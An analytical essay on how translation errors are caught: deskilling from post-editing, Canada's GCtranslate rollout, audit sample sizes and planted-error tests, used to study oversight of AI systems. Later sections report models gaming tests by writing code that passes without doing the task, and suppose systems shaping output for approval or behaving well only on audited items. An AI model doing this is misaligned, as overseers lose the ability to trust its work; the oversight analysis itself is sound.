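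Most of the evidence about translators' skill comes from what they and their employers say. The translators interviewed for *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (2026) described a personal style refined through continuous practice. They did not see translation tools only as a threat, and credited them with helping to keep work consistent. *A longitudinal investigation of translation trainees' translation and post-editing competence development I* (Lesznyák, 2026) reviews earlier surveys and reports that agencies look for much the same skills in translators and post-editors. The researchers who ran those surveys thought that people who had not fully learned to translate were unlikely to cope with post-editing, which adds a further layer of skills. Hungarian professionals agreed that post-editing builds on translation, but hesitated when asked which skills were specific to it.

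These people know the work well, but their opinions about what a skill requires don't measure whether it has declined. To measure that, researchers would have to give translators faulty translations to check, let some of them spend a few years mainly post-editing, and test everyone again. The interviews and surveys didn't include such a test.

Researchers have come closer to such a test in medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied doctors' work on days when the software was off in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025).

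The study covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI software at the end of 2021 and then used it only on some dates. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before, and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

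Detection fell by about a fifth in relative terms. A good checker who catches 90 of 100 wrong translations would catch 71 after the same relative drop, so she would miss 29 instead of 10.

But the study gives only limited support to the idea that using AI made the doctors worse, because other things also changed between the two periods it compared. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The patients also differed, although the fall in detection remained after adjusting for age and sex. The fall was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, which could partly be a return to normal after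 an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* looked for evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI and found direct evidence only in this study. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the study, told Scientific American that more studies were needed to confirm the effect.

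He also worked on a Norwegian trial that did not find it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The trial measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

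| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's odds of finding a polyp differed significantly between the first stage and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish ratio, 0.69, lies outside that range, so a fall that large is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The figures for inexperienced doctors are less certain because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage.

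Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the loss might come from a habit of relying on the software, which fades once doctors stop using it. The difference in measures may also matter. The Norwegian count left out polyps under five millimetres, and the Polish doctors may have become worse at finding small growths, since their count of advanced adenomas held steady.

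A translator who post-edits every day is more like the Polish doctors than the Norwegian ones, because she always has the machine. But the bowel software marks things a doctor might miss, while a machine's draft may contain the error the translator has to find. The doctors also still did the whole examination themselves, even with the software, whereas a post-editor no longer writes the first version. These differences could make the loss of skill greater in translation, but the colonoscopy data can't show whether they do.

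### How senior checkers are made

Junior translators traditionally learn on routine work such as manuals, forms and simple letters. If machines take that work, juniors could get less practice and fewer of them stay in the profession, so years later there could be fewer senior translators who can judge difficult texts.

An invented profession shows how late. Suppose that 40 translators start each year, each works for 30 years, and it takes ten years to become senior. If the number of new translators halves, the profession changes like this:

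| Years after entry halves | Juniors | Seniors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 800 | 1,200 |
| 10 | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 200 | 600 | 800 |
| 30 | 200 | 400 | 600 |

When fewer people enter translation, the number of senior translators stays the same for the first ten years, so a client looking for an experienced checker would not notice the drop. If neural machine translation had halved entry in 2016, a shortage of seniors would only now be starting to appear. The shortage would not appear until the 2030s if the drop began with chatbots.

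Head counts could also miss a decline in skill entirely. If 40 people a year continue to enter the profession but spend their first decade correcting drafts, the table still shows 800 seniors. Whether those seniors can do what today's seniors do depends on how much people learn from correcting drafts.

Some of this argument describes what has already happened. Post-editing has gone from a marginal activity to a central one in the language industry, and its lower price is well documented. *From Producing to Validating* adds interviews with freelancers, who report that clients now use AI for routine work and hire people to repair the results for less money. Rajpal treats these as the early effects. He predicts that workers who spend years on repairs will lose their old craft without gaining a new one, and that better AI will then take over the repairs too. The interview study was still in progress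 when he wrote, and his paper argues a position without testing it.

Rajpal extends the argument to programmers, who increasingly review code written by AI. He expects staff engineers to do better than freelancers, because their employers pay for training and their colleagues review their work. If he is right, the loss of practice depends partly on how employers organise the job, and translation organisations also have some remedies.

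There are also reasons to doubt the prediction. Correcting drafts exposes a junior translator to far more text than she could translate herself, and a good editor learns from other people's mistakes. In Norway, the inexperienced doctors did no worse after a period with AI than before it, though they may have gained experience in the meantime. But if the surveys Lesznyák reviews are right that post-editing requires full translation skill and more, juniors who start with post-editing are starting with the harder task.

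The figures on young translators don't establish whether people able to check translations are becoming fewer. ELIA, a European association of language companies, reports that people under 30 remain significantly underrepresented in the industry's annual survey despite efforts to reach them. This could be because young people have stopped entering the profession or because young translators are less likely to answer the survey. Counting new translators by age over several years, from tax or census records, would help separate the two explanations, but it would not measure how well those translators could spot a wrong translation.

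## How translation organisations check work and keep checkers competent

Most clients of translation organisations are monolingual users, so the organisations have long needed ways to catch errors their clients would miss and to make sure their checkers are competent.

### Revision and full post-editing

Translation companies mostly follow two standards from the International Organization for Standardization. ISO 17100, published in 2015, covers human translation. It requires a second person, the reviser, to compare the translation with the original. The reviser needs a translator's qualifications and experience in the subject. A translator can qualify with a degree in translation, another degree and two years of full-time translation work, or five years of full-time translation work.

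Revision guards against mistakes that translators can't see in their own work. If a translator has misread the landlord's "until" as "from", she will probably misread it again when she checks her draft. A reviser reads the Polish without that misreading in mind. The standard also describes an optional step called review, in which someone reads only the translation and judges whether it suits its purpose. A reviewer may know the subject well, but like an inbound user, she checks the text without using the original.

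ISO 17100 does not apply to machine output that a person has corrected. ISO 18587, from 2017, covers that work, which it calls full post-editing. A qualified post-editor checks the machine's draft against the original and corrects it until it is comparable to a human translation. This guards against repairing only the sentences that read badly, which would leave the fluent errors in place. But because the machine replaces the translator, usually only one person has read both texts, instead of the two required under ISO 17100.

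Both standards regulate a process. A company's records can show that a qualified person worked on every job, but not how many of the errors that person caught.

### Certifying people

Interpreters leave no text for anyone to revise, so organisations have to check their competence beforehand. Certification exams help screen out people who speak both languages but interpret badly.

Skill can fade after a certification exam. NAATI, the Australian certifying body, asks translators and interpreters to renew their certification every three years with evidence of recent work and training, normally without retaking the test. This catches people who have stopped practising, but not those whose regular work is poor.

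Aviation comes closer to true retesting. The International Civil Aviation Organization recommends that pilots and air traffic controllers whose English is at the minimum working level be reassessed at least every three years.

### Canada's Translation Bureau

Canada's federal government works in English and French, and its Translation Bureau serves the departments. The government employs 1,300 people to translate, according to Reevely and Hemmadi's *Ottawa rushes to build its own AI translator* (2025). The Bureau plans to reduce its staff by 339 between 2025 and 2030 by not replacing people who leave, according to The Canadian Press' *Union calls out Carney government over cuts to translation bureau* (2026). A letter from translation professors, *Nos droits linguistiques menacés par des machines* (2025), puts the cut at a quarter of the staff. Some of the 339 will be managers and administrators,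 and the department responsible for the Bureau told The Canadian Press that the final number depends on client demand.

The Bureau has used machine translation since about 1977, starting with weather alerts, and its translators have had neural systems since 2017. In June 2025 it released a tool for other public servants, now called GCtranslate, trained on the Bureau's archive of eight billion words. The Government of Canada's *GCtranslate* (2025) reports that the tool translated more than 60 million words in its first three months, when a single department was using it. The government-wide rollout began on 30 April 2026, and the total had passed 300 million words by June, according to the Government of Canada's *GCtranslate deployed government-wide to support official languages in the federal public service* (2026).

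Zepporah Toh, a senior director in the department that built GCtranslate, explained the tool's purpose in a talk published by the Canada School of Public Service, *The GCtranslate Prototype, by Public Services and Procurement Canada* (2026). Employees were pasting government text into free websites because they did not want to wait days or weeks for a translation. She added that much of what they now put through GCtranslate had never gone to the Bureau.

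Toh also said that in three months the tool had translated four times the Bureau's usual annual volume. This can't be right for the Bureau as a whole, because if the 60 million words were four years' work, each of the 1,300 employees would translate only about 11,500 words a year, roughly a week's output for a professional. She may have meant the Bureau's work for her own department. The announcements do not give the share of the Bureau's own translations that start as machine drafts.

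### Who reviews what

The rules sort texts by the harm an error could do, which reserves scarce checkers for the texts that need them. Under the Translation Bureau's *Using artificial intelligence for translation purposes*, a professional should review the translation or do it from scratch if an error could damage someone's reputation, misinform people, lead to complaints or legal action, endanger health or safety, or violate someone's language rights. The table combines the examples in Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GCtranslate*, a set of slides for employees, with the rules in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Policy Implementation Notice for Departmental Adoption of GCtranslate*.

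| Text | Examples | Review |
|---|---|---|
| High impact | Laws, Cabinet papers, news releases, safety advisories, contracts | A professional translator must review it |
| Routine and internal | Informal emails, meeting invitations, chat messages, minutes | "Strongly recommended", without naming a reviewer |

The five questions are well chosen because a person can answer them without reading the translation. An employee who writes an English memo about a chemical spill knows that an error could hurt someone, even if she knows no French. Her answers will sometimes be wrong, for example if the minutes of a routine meeting later become evidence in a dispute.

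The weak point is the second row. The slides tell employees that they "must carefully review" the tool's output, and Parks Canada's *Discover GCtranslate* (2026) warns its staff that the output may contain errors. The employees' union told The Canadian Press that more than 90% of federal translation goes from English into French. An English speaker with little French who translates in that direction is an outbound user, and she cannot review the French however careful she is.

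The Translation Bureau's *Using new language technologies and machine translation* was stricter about free translation websites, recommending them only for text that nobody would distribute or that a professional would revise first. The new notice requires institutions to confirm within 90 days that they have installed GCtranslate, but it does not require them to report how many translations were reviewed or what the reviewers found.

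### Errors reported in the first six months

In autumn 2026 Canadian media reported that GCtranslate, the government's AI translation tool, had made many mistakes in its first six months. *Quand la traduction automatique dérape*, from the radio station 98.5 FM, gave two examples. The tool turned "Buy Canadian Policy", the name of a purchasing policy, into "Acheter une politique canadienne", which means "to buy a Canadian policy". It also mistook the "cum" in "cum growth", short for "cumulative growth", for the slang word for semen. MobileSyrup's *The government's AI translation tool keeps making mistakes* (2026) reported the problem on 3 November.

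The station credits a journalistic investigation but does not name it. It is unclear whether translators, employees or members of the public first noticed the errors. It is also unclear whether the six months run from the first launch in June 2025 or the wider one in April 2026.

One of the two errors would have been easier for an employee to catch. "Sperme croissance" would alarm most English speakers, but "Acheter une politique canadienne" is grammatical French, and someone who knew no French would have needed a backtranslation to see the problem. The government's slides show a subtler case, "bin" translated as "poubelle" without context. *Poubelle* is correct for a rubbish bin but wrong for a storage bin, so a checker needs to know both languages and see the surrounding sentence.

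Two phrases out of more than 300 million words do not show how often the tool fails. The government has announced that translators assess the output, but it does not appear to have published an error rate.

### How much an audit has to read

A random sample can supply that rate. Suppose that a share *e* of translations are wrong, and that a checker catches a share *s* of the wrong ones she reads. Each item she draws at random then has a chance *es* of showing her an error. The chance that she finds nothing in *n* items is (1 − *es*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, this has to be 0.05 or less, so

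*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *es*).

If 1% of the items are wrong, a checker who never misses an error has to read 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If she catches only 80% of errors, she has to read 373.

| Share of items that are wrong | Catches every error | Catches 80% | Catches half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 74 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 373 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,744 | 5,990 |
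| 0.01% | 29,956 | 37,446 | 59,914 |

The answer is close to 3/(*es*), so an error that is a tenth as common takes ten times as much reading. If the items are 20-word sentences and the checker reads 1,000 words an hour, reading all 299 takes her about six hours. At one error in 10,000 sentences, she would need about 600 hours, or four months of full-time work.

The number of sentences to check barely depends on how much text there is. A sample of 299 would do as well for everything GCtranslate has produced, some 15 million sentences of that length, as for one department's emails. If the checker finds no errors, she can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. At a rate of 0.5%, 75,000 of the 15 million sentences would be wrong, and she would still have a 22% chance of finding no errors in her sample.

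A single sample can also miss a high error rate in one kind of text. Suppose legal texts make up 2% of all sentences, and 20% of legal sentences are wrong, compared with 0.6% of the rest. The overall error rate is about 1%, but a sample of 299 would contain only about six legal sentences. The auditor would do better to sample each kind of text separately, using the categories from the Bureau's sorting by risk.

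Sampling is a poor defence against errors that are very rare and very harmful. Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden* repeats an example that a medical translator gave the BBC, in which a machine read the Greek letter μ, for "micro", as "milli", which multiplies a dose by a thousand. Software or a monolingual reader can compare every number and unit with the original, so finding such errors should not be left to random samples.

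Some institutions test a system before they adopt it. The registrar's office of Canada's Supreme Court translated several decisions by machine as a trial and found errors and inconsistencies, according to National Magazine's *AI is not the panacea to translate court rulings*. A trial this small is enough to reject a system that often makes mistakes, but it can't establish that a system is safe, for the reason shown in the table.

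### Testing the checkers

The audit's estimate of the number of errors depends on *s*, the share of errors the checker catches, which the organisation has to measure. When a checker finds 24 errors in 1,000 items, the true number is about 30 if she catches 80% of errors and about 60 if she catches 40%.

A manager can measure *s* by mixing known bad translations into ordinary work and counting how many the checker marks. If the checker catches 40 out of 50, the estimated rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 67% to 89%. Airport security tests its staff this way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. The measured rate may be too high if people find planted errors easier to spot than natural ones, as the AskQE software did. The best test items are mistakes that real systems have made and bilinguals have confirmed. Someone must also remove every planted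 error before the text goes out.

Double marking can estimate how many errors checkers miss without planting any. Two checkers read the same texts without seeing each other's marks. Suppose Anna finds 40 errors, Ben finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. Anna caught 24 of Ben's 30, so her detection rate is about 80%, and Ben caught 24 of Anna's 40, so his is about 60%. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50 errors. They found 46 between them, so there are about four that neither caught.

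This estimate assumes that the two checkers miss errors independently. If both tend to overlook the same fluent mistakes, the overlap between their lists makes each look more reliable than she is, and the true total is higher than the estimate. Errors that neither ever notices add nothing to the estimate, however many texts they read. A third person who translates some of the originals without seeing the machine's draft could expose a few of these errors.

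Working without the machine would also keep translators in practice, though the colonoscopy studies disagree on whether people lose skill by working with AI. If 1,000 translators each spent one working day in twenty without the machine, the loss would be part of the output of 50 full-time translators.

Few translation bodies seem to do all of this. Revision, post-editing and entry exams are established practice, and at least two graders mark each American Translators Association certification exam. Researchers who pay people to score machine translation often slip in damaged sentences to identify careless raters. The Canadian government offers a workshop, described in *La traduction automatique face aux problèmes fréquents en traduction*, where translators and revisers practise spotting a machine's mistakes, but it does not measure their performance. The Treasury Board notice, the Bureau's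 five questions and the slides for employees do not mention planted errors, routine double marking or scheduled work without the machine, so for everyday checking these remain proposals, at least in Canada.

### A few experts and many overseers

The same methods could help an organisation whose non-expert staff approve an AI system's work, provided some experts can still judge it. Suppose 1,000 employees approve AI-written summaries of case files, and the organisation can afford only a handful of experts. The experts closely study 400 summaries, 200 right and 200 wrong. The organisation then slips 20 right and 20 wrong summaries into each employee's normal work.

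This gives 20,000 judgements of wrong summaries but requires only 400 expert readings, so the organisation learns how often its staff as a whole accept bad work, which is *b* in the first section's formula. It could also compare groups who use different aids. It would learn much less about individuals, because an employee who accepts 6 of her 20 wrong summaries might have a true rate anywhere from 15% to 52%. It could still identify people who approve everything.

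The arrangement makes the experts' competence matter more. If they miss a kind of error, they will mark it as correct, and 1,000 people will get credit for accepting it. So the experts need testing too, and enough original work to stay good at the task. They also have to keep replacing the summaries, because a new version of the system may make different mistakes and staff will start to recognise the old summaries.

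Funding for checkers can shrink when demand for translation falls. In Canada, the Bureau is cutting staff because departments are asking for fewer translations. But employees who can't see the errors in a machine's French have little reason to ask for a translator, so falling demand is weak evidence of falling need. A pool of experts who audit and calibrate other people's decisions would need a budget that does not depend on those people requesting help, and salaries high enough to keep the experts. In a Swedish union survey that Realtid reports, 46% of translators said that pay was under pressure, and a third had changed careers or were considering it.

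### Cost, and review as a formality

One argument against more checking is that it takes time. Canada's weather service has asked contractors for software that would translate its alerts with no human involvement, according to Western Standard's *Federal agency eyes AI to replace human translators for weather alerts*. At present, a bilingual team on call day and night corrects the machine's drafts. The government lists safety advisories among the texts where an error could have serious consequences. But the service has to publish alerts in both languages at once, so a slow check of the French can delay the English warning too, and a late warning of freezing rain also does harm. The service could send alerts immediately and have translators audit a sample the next day. That would catch a recurring error, but too late for the people who had read the first faulty alert.

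The cost of having people read all of GCtranslate's output is a weaker objection than it may seem, at least at the scale of its first year. 167 full-time staff, each reading 1,000 words an hour for 150 hours a month, could have read all 300 million words. At half that speed it would have taken 333, almost exactly as many people as the Bureau plans to lose. Reading every chat message would still waste their time, and the volume will grow as the remaining departments get the tool.

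A rule that sends everything to a professional may leave more text unchecked than a looser rule would, if impatient employees go back to free translation websites.

Review can also become a formality, because a reviser who has seen many good translations in a row may be less suspicious of the next. Our Languages' *Machine translation and AI in legal translation* cautions that less experienced translators may trust machine text too readily. Poirier and Roy studied machine-translated news at La Presse Canadienne, the French-language counterpart of The Canadian Press, and concluded that human correction was indispensable but fallible.

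Staff at a Swiss non-profit that translates Wikipedia articles with AI spent 1,068 hours on a sample of 119 articles, about nine hours each, and changed 27% of the machine's text before publication, Realtid reports. Only 5% to 6% of the errors altered the meaning. Wikipedia's editors nevertheless restricted several of the non-profit's paid translators this year after finding invented content in their articles, including false references. The founder replies that editors have flagged well under 1% of the articles, but that figure leaves out any problems nobody noticed.

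Suppose 100 of 10,000 translations are wrong. A reviser who catches 80% of errors leaves 20. If her attention slips and she catches only 20%, she leaves 80, but the department records 10,000 reviewed translations either way. Adding a second reviser does not necessarily help. Two people who each catch 80% of errors independently would miss 4%. If each relaxes because the other is there, and both drop to 50%, they would miss 25%, more than the 20% that one attentive reviser misses. Planting known errors in the texts would reveal the drop in attention in either case, and would cost a department far less than a second reading of every text.

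## Where the comparison with overseeing superhuman AI fails

Planting known errors can show how careful a checker is only because somebody knows which translations are wrong. People who read both languages can be paid to find that out. In 2025 the organisers of WMT, a conference that has compared translation systems every year since 2006, had bilingual annotators mark the errors in translations between about 15 pairs of languages. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of judgements and the average time per judgement for 14 of the pairs. Together these come to about 106,000 judgements and 2,100 hours, a little more than one person's working year.

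Developers can pay bilinguals to check translations, but nobody would be qualified to check a superhuman system's output. This makes translation the easier problem, and the difference matters most for measurement. Researchers could calculate how often readers accepted bad translations only because bilinguals had marked the bad ones. The readers did not have those marks when they decided, and an overseer would not have them either. The experiments are therefore still evidence about how people behave when they can't check, although their method would not work on a superhuman system.

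### Machines against professional translators

This difference matters less as translation systems approach the level of the people who grade their output. Each year the WMT organisers pay agencies to translate the test texts and rank these translations alongside the machine ones. Annotators who read both languages mark each error as minor or major, then score the passage from 0 to 100. The organisers then sort the entries into groups whose scores differ by a statistically significant amount. In 2025 the human translation was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs.

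The table shows its group for 13 of the pairs. Agreement is the correlation between the scores that different annotators gave the same passages, where 1 is perfect. A dash means that Kocmi and colleagues give no figure or that only one annotator scored the pair.

| Translation | Group of the human translation | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 1 (alone) | 0.69 |
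| English to Japanese | 1 (alone) | 0.28 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 0.96 |
| English to Estonian | 1 | 0.53 |
| English to Korean | 1 | – |
| Japanese to Chinese | 1 | – |
| English to Ukrainian | 2 | 0.64 |
| English to Chinese | 2 | 0.23 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 2 | 0.35 |
| Czech to German | 2 | – |
| English to Czech | 3 | – |
| English to Russian | 3 | 0.36 |
| English to Serbian | 4 | 0.57 |

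The Icelandic translator beat the best machine, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 20 points. The Serbian translator finished behind three groups of machines. In 2024 the human translation was in the top group for seven of 11 language pairs, but the pairs were different and the 2025 texts were deliberately harder, so the two years' results do not establish a trend.

These results do not show that any of the systems is superhuman in the sense of beating every expert. Each human entry came from one agency, and a different sponsor paid for each language pair, so the quality of the human translations probably varied. The annotators varied too, and the two who judged Ukrainian averaged 0.3 seconds per English word, about enough time to read one of the two texts at a normal pace. WMT organiser Tom Kocmi told Slator that claims of human parity are unreliable.

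For most passages, at least one entry earned a nearly perfect score of 90 to 100, but even the best single system often scored lower. A good translation usually existed, but a monolingual user would have had no reliable way to pick it out.

According to *In the Blind* (2026), annotators have since marked 561,481 errors in the 2026 entries from 48 systems and classed almost half of the errors as major. The count includes weak systems as well as strong ones. The published data also leave out the type of error, so they do not show how many errors a reader without the original would have noticed.

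Some early evidence on how people compared with machines that year comes from *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), which used a language model to rank the entries in 21 language pairs. Translations that people made by correcting a machine's draft had an average rank of 1.3, the best of any entry, while those that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3, in the middle of the table. If human annotators agree with this ranking, professionals can still improve on a machine's draft but no longer beat the best systems when they translate from scratch. But the model may rank translations higher for staying close to the structure of the original, as corrected drafts tend to do.

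Machine translation still makes many errors on everyday text. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), the Chinese company Tencent examined 5,000 real-world samples and found at least one accuracy problem in 56% of its previous model's translations. It reports that the new model cuts the share with mistranslations by 43%, which would leave about 32% if both figures count the same kinds of errors. Automatic judges counted the errors, many of which may be minor.

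### When the expert is no better than the system

A bilingual checker who translates worse than the machine is closer to the position of someone overseeing a superhuman system. She can read both texts, but her own translation is no longer a reliable standard. If she marks the Serbian machines by how closely they match the agency's translation, she will penalise them for improving on it.

Her rejections also become weaker evidence as the system improves, even if her skill stays the same. Suppose she rejects 80% of bad translations and mistakenly rejects 5% of good ones. If 200 of 1,000 translations are bad, she rejects 160 of those and 40 good ones, so four in five of her rejections are right. If only 10 are bad, she rejects 8 of them and about 50 good ones, so six in seven of her rejections are wrong.

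She could try to correct for this. Let *e* be the share of translations that are bad, *s* the share of bad ones she rejects, *f* the share of good ones she rejects, and *q* the share she rejects overall. Then

*e* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

In the example with ten bad translations, *q* is 5.75%, and the formula gives the right answer, 1%, if *f* is exactly 5%. If the organisation believes *f* is 4%, it will conclude that 2.3% of the translations are bad. If it believes *f* is 6%, it will conclude that none are. To measure *f* well enough, it needs translations it knows to be good, which requires a better judge than the one it is testing.

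Adding more experts helps less than one might hope, because experts disagree with each other. Tencent had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English. The standard deviation of the scores for each translation averaged 15.6 points out of 100. The annotators' preferences between two translations of the same text, as shown by their scores, matched the reference ranking 54.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. An automatic judge matched it 59.9% of the time, which was better than seven of the ten annotators, even though senior translators had built the reference ranking by revising the annotators' own scores.

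Tencent also reports that its judge is far more consistent than people, with an average standard deviation of 3.3 points over ten runs. But this compares ten people with one program run ten times. A program that makes the same mistake every time would also look consistent.

Software has the same weakness when it replaces experts. Kocmi and colleagues had two language models score the human translations, and the Icelandic one averaged 72.9, among the lowest scores. People who read Icelandic placed it 20 points above the best machine translation. The two models' scores for it also differed by 15 points, and Kocmi and colleagues suspect that one model underrated it because its developers had not optimised the model for Icelandic. They did not use language models as judges for Bhojpuri and Maasai, since nobody had established that they worked for those languages. So software is least reliable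 as a substitute for bilingual checkers in some of the languages where good checkers are hardest to find.

Experts can still find differences between translations by looking more closely. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reassessed a sample of the 2024 WMT texts, for which the original annotations had put seven of the eight entries in a single group. Using a more detailed procedure, human annotators separated the eight into seven groups. They also rated the machines above the human translation on accuracy, though the overall order depended on the method. People can sometimes judge work that they couldn't have produced, and most hopes for scalable oversight depend on this. The 2024 texts show that this can hold for machines slightly better than one human translation, but they are not evidence that it holds for machines far better than any human translation.

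### How firmly the original settles what is correct

Although professionals disagree this much, the original text does settle some questions about what is correct. Two Polish speakers would soon agree on whether the landlord's message lets the tenant use the boiler before the plumber comes. The annotators disagree partly about how heavily to penalize a clumsy phrase or which of two acceptable versions is better. Some of the disagreement also arises because they overlook errors. Alon Lavie, who works on WMT's evaluation of automatic judges, told Slator that human evaluators miss different subsets of errors.

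Many tasks that people give to AI systems have no equivalent of the original text. If a minister asks for the best way to reduce hospital waiting times, there is no document that the answer must match, and experts would disagree about the facts and about whose waiting time matters most. Such advice is harder to oversee than a translation. The acceptance rates from translation experiments also have no obvious counterpart for this kind of advice, because researchers would first have to decide which answers were wrong.

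The comparison fits best where the AI system's output has to agree with an existing source, as when it summarises a case file or answers a question about a contract. For advice, the comparison still partly holds if an organisation separates the claims that have a source from the judgements that don't. An overseer can ask someone to check whether a paper advising a minister reports a hospital's figures correctly, even if nobody can judge its recommendation.

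### Accidents and output shaped for approval

Most translation errors are accidents. A translation app that drops the "not" from a landlord's message doesn't do so because the tenant is likely to believe the result. An AI system might choose a false answer because its overseers are likely to believe it, if its training has rewarded whatever they accept.

AI developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 describe models that exploited weaknesses in the tests used to score them, for example by writing code that passed a test without doing the task. Some agents in Anthropic's 2026 experiment with automated researchers also took such shortcuts.

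Translation systems are now coming under similar pressure. WMT's organisers use automatic judges to choose which systems people will evaluate, and some teams trained their systems directly on the score from one of these judges. One entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human annotators rated it considerably lower than the best systems. Training on a judge's score can produce such a gap, but other biases in the judges could too.

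People who could read both languages revealed the gap by scoring the same translations. An organisation with only the automatic judges would have seen the system at the top of nearly every list.

This difference makes AI oversight harder, and suggests that the translation experiments underestimate how often people overseeing AI would accept bad work. The errors that fooled museum visitors were written to test them, not produced by thousands of rounds of training on what visitors believe. Wen and co-authors found that training on human approval made wrong answers more convincing, which supports the same conclusion.

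Some safeguards also depend on errors being accidental. Disagreement between two translation systems is useful to an analyst because neither is trying to hide its mistakes. Two AI systems with the same training might have the same reason to mislead her. Similarly, an audit of 299 randomly chosen translations works because errors are scattered through the text. If a system could tell which outputs the auditor would read, it could take care only with those.

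An auditor can remove that opportunity by drawing the sample after the system has finished, so random audits still work fairly well despite this difference. But they are no better at catching rare sabotage than any other rare error. If one output in 10,000 is sabotage, a sample of 299 has a 3% chance of including it, and the auditor must still recognise it.

### A text to accept or an agent that acts

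A translation has no effect until someone acts on it, so a person can hold it back, ask someone who reads both languages, or take a precaution in the meantime. The tenant, for example, can leave the boiler off until Thursday whatever the message says. But an AI agent that sends emails, moves money or changes files may have acted before anyone reads its report.

A check good enough for a single translation can be too weak for a task with many steps. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, each with a 1% chance of being harmful, and a person who must approve each step catches 80% of the harmful ones. Each step then still has a 0.2% chance of doing harm. Over the whole task, the chance that at least one harmful step gets through is about 10%, compared with about 39% without the check. This assumes the person stays equally alert throughout, which is unlikely.

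Some translations are more like actions. A weather alert in faulty French reaches the public at once, and an asylum applicant can't easily take back a mistranslated statement. Outbound translation in general is closer to what an AI agent does, because the user sends text to other people and may never learn how they understood it.

Canada's practice of sorting texts by the harm an error could do also applies to AI agents, where it is more urgent. A developer can let an agent read files freely but require approval before it deletes them. This works less well when the overseer must understand the technical details to recognise a dangerous step. If an agent asks to "clear old temporary data", a person who doesn't know what the data are for cannot tell whether the step is routine or irreversible.

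### Evidence from outside the text

Readers of translations usually have more than the text to go on. A tenant with a translated message about a leak, for example, already knows about the leak, and she can call the landlord or ask a neighbour about the message. People in a conversation can judge from each other's faces and replies whether they were understood. This makes a translation easier to check than an AI system's work on things its overseer has never seen.

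The speech texts at WMT show how much a cue can add. The organisers made transcripts with speech recognition software, which introduced errors, and gave the systems both the transcripts and the videos. For the Czech recordings, the human translators first corrected the transcripts by watching the videos. Speech received the lowest scores of the main types of text, probably because so many systems carried the transcripts' errors into the translation. When a misheard word still looked right in the transcript, even careful reading of the transcript could not have recovered what was said.

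A cue helps users check a translation only if it would probably have been different had the translation been wrong. The bulldozer in the West Bank photograph did not help, because it would have been there whatever the caption meant.

An overseer can question an AI system for an hour, read its written reasoning or ask it for a chart, but a mistake or deception in the system's work can affect all of these too, so she may not have as much of an advantage over the tenant as she seems to. Checking a balance on the bank's own website, or phoning a customer to confirm a refund the agent reported, is closer to asking the tenant's neighbour. Developers could arrange for overseers to have such evidence in advance, while an ordinary translation reader has to rely on whatever is around her.

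### Could translation be the harder case?

For someone who cannot understand the output, a translation is harder to check than much of what AI systems produce. A person who cannot read code can run a program and see whether it sorts her invoices. She can give a mathematical proof to a proof checker, a program that accepts it only if every step follows from fixed rules. She cannot test a translation in either way. If many AI outputs are easy to test without being understood, we can learn little about overseeing them from the struggles of translation users.

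The objection is right about some tasks, and even about parts of translation. Tencent's model also translates text for video games, which contains hidden tags that mark where the game should insert a player's name or change a colour. A single broken tag can crash the game. A program can confirm that every tag is still there, so a producer who reads no Chinese can rule out that fault, but the same check would pass a line that mistranslates "ally" as "enemy".

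Tests of code are similarly limited to what someone thought to test. The invoice program may work on this month's invoices and fail on the first one in a foreign currency. It could also send copies to a stranger, which no test of the sorting would reveal. Proof checkers are much stricter, but someone has to write the formal statement they check.

Suppose a shop owner wants proof that her payment software never charges an order twice. An AI system turns this into a formal statement and proves it, and the checker accepts the proof. If the statement covers only website orders, the proof is valid but the software can still charge telephone orders twice. Unless the owner reads formal logic, she is an outbound user. She could ask another system to translate the statement back into English, but a careless backtranslation might say "no order is charged twice" and omit the restriction to website orders.

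Testing reduces what people have to take on trust, often greatly, and leaves a smaller problem of the same kind as translation. For example, an expert can check a short formal statement much more easily than a 200-page proof. This objection to the comparison does not apply to work that cannot be tested at all, such as a legal opinion or a history of a dispute.

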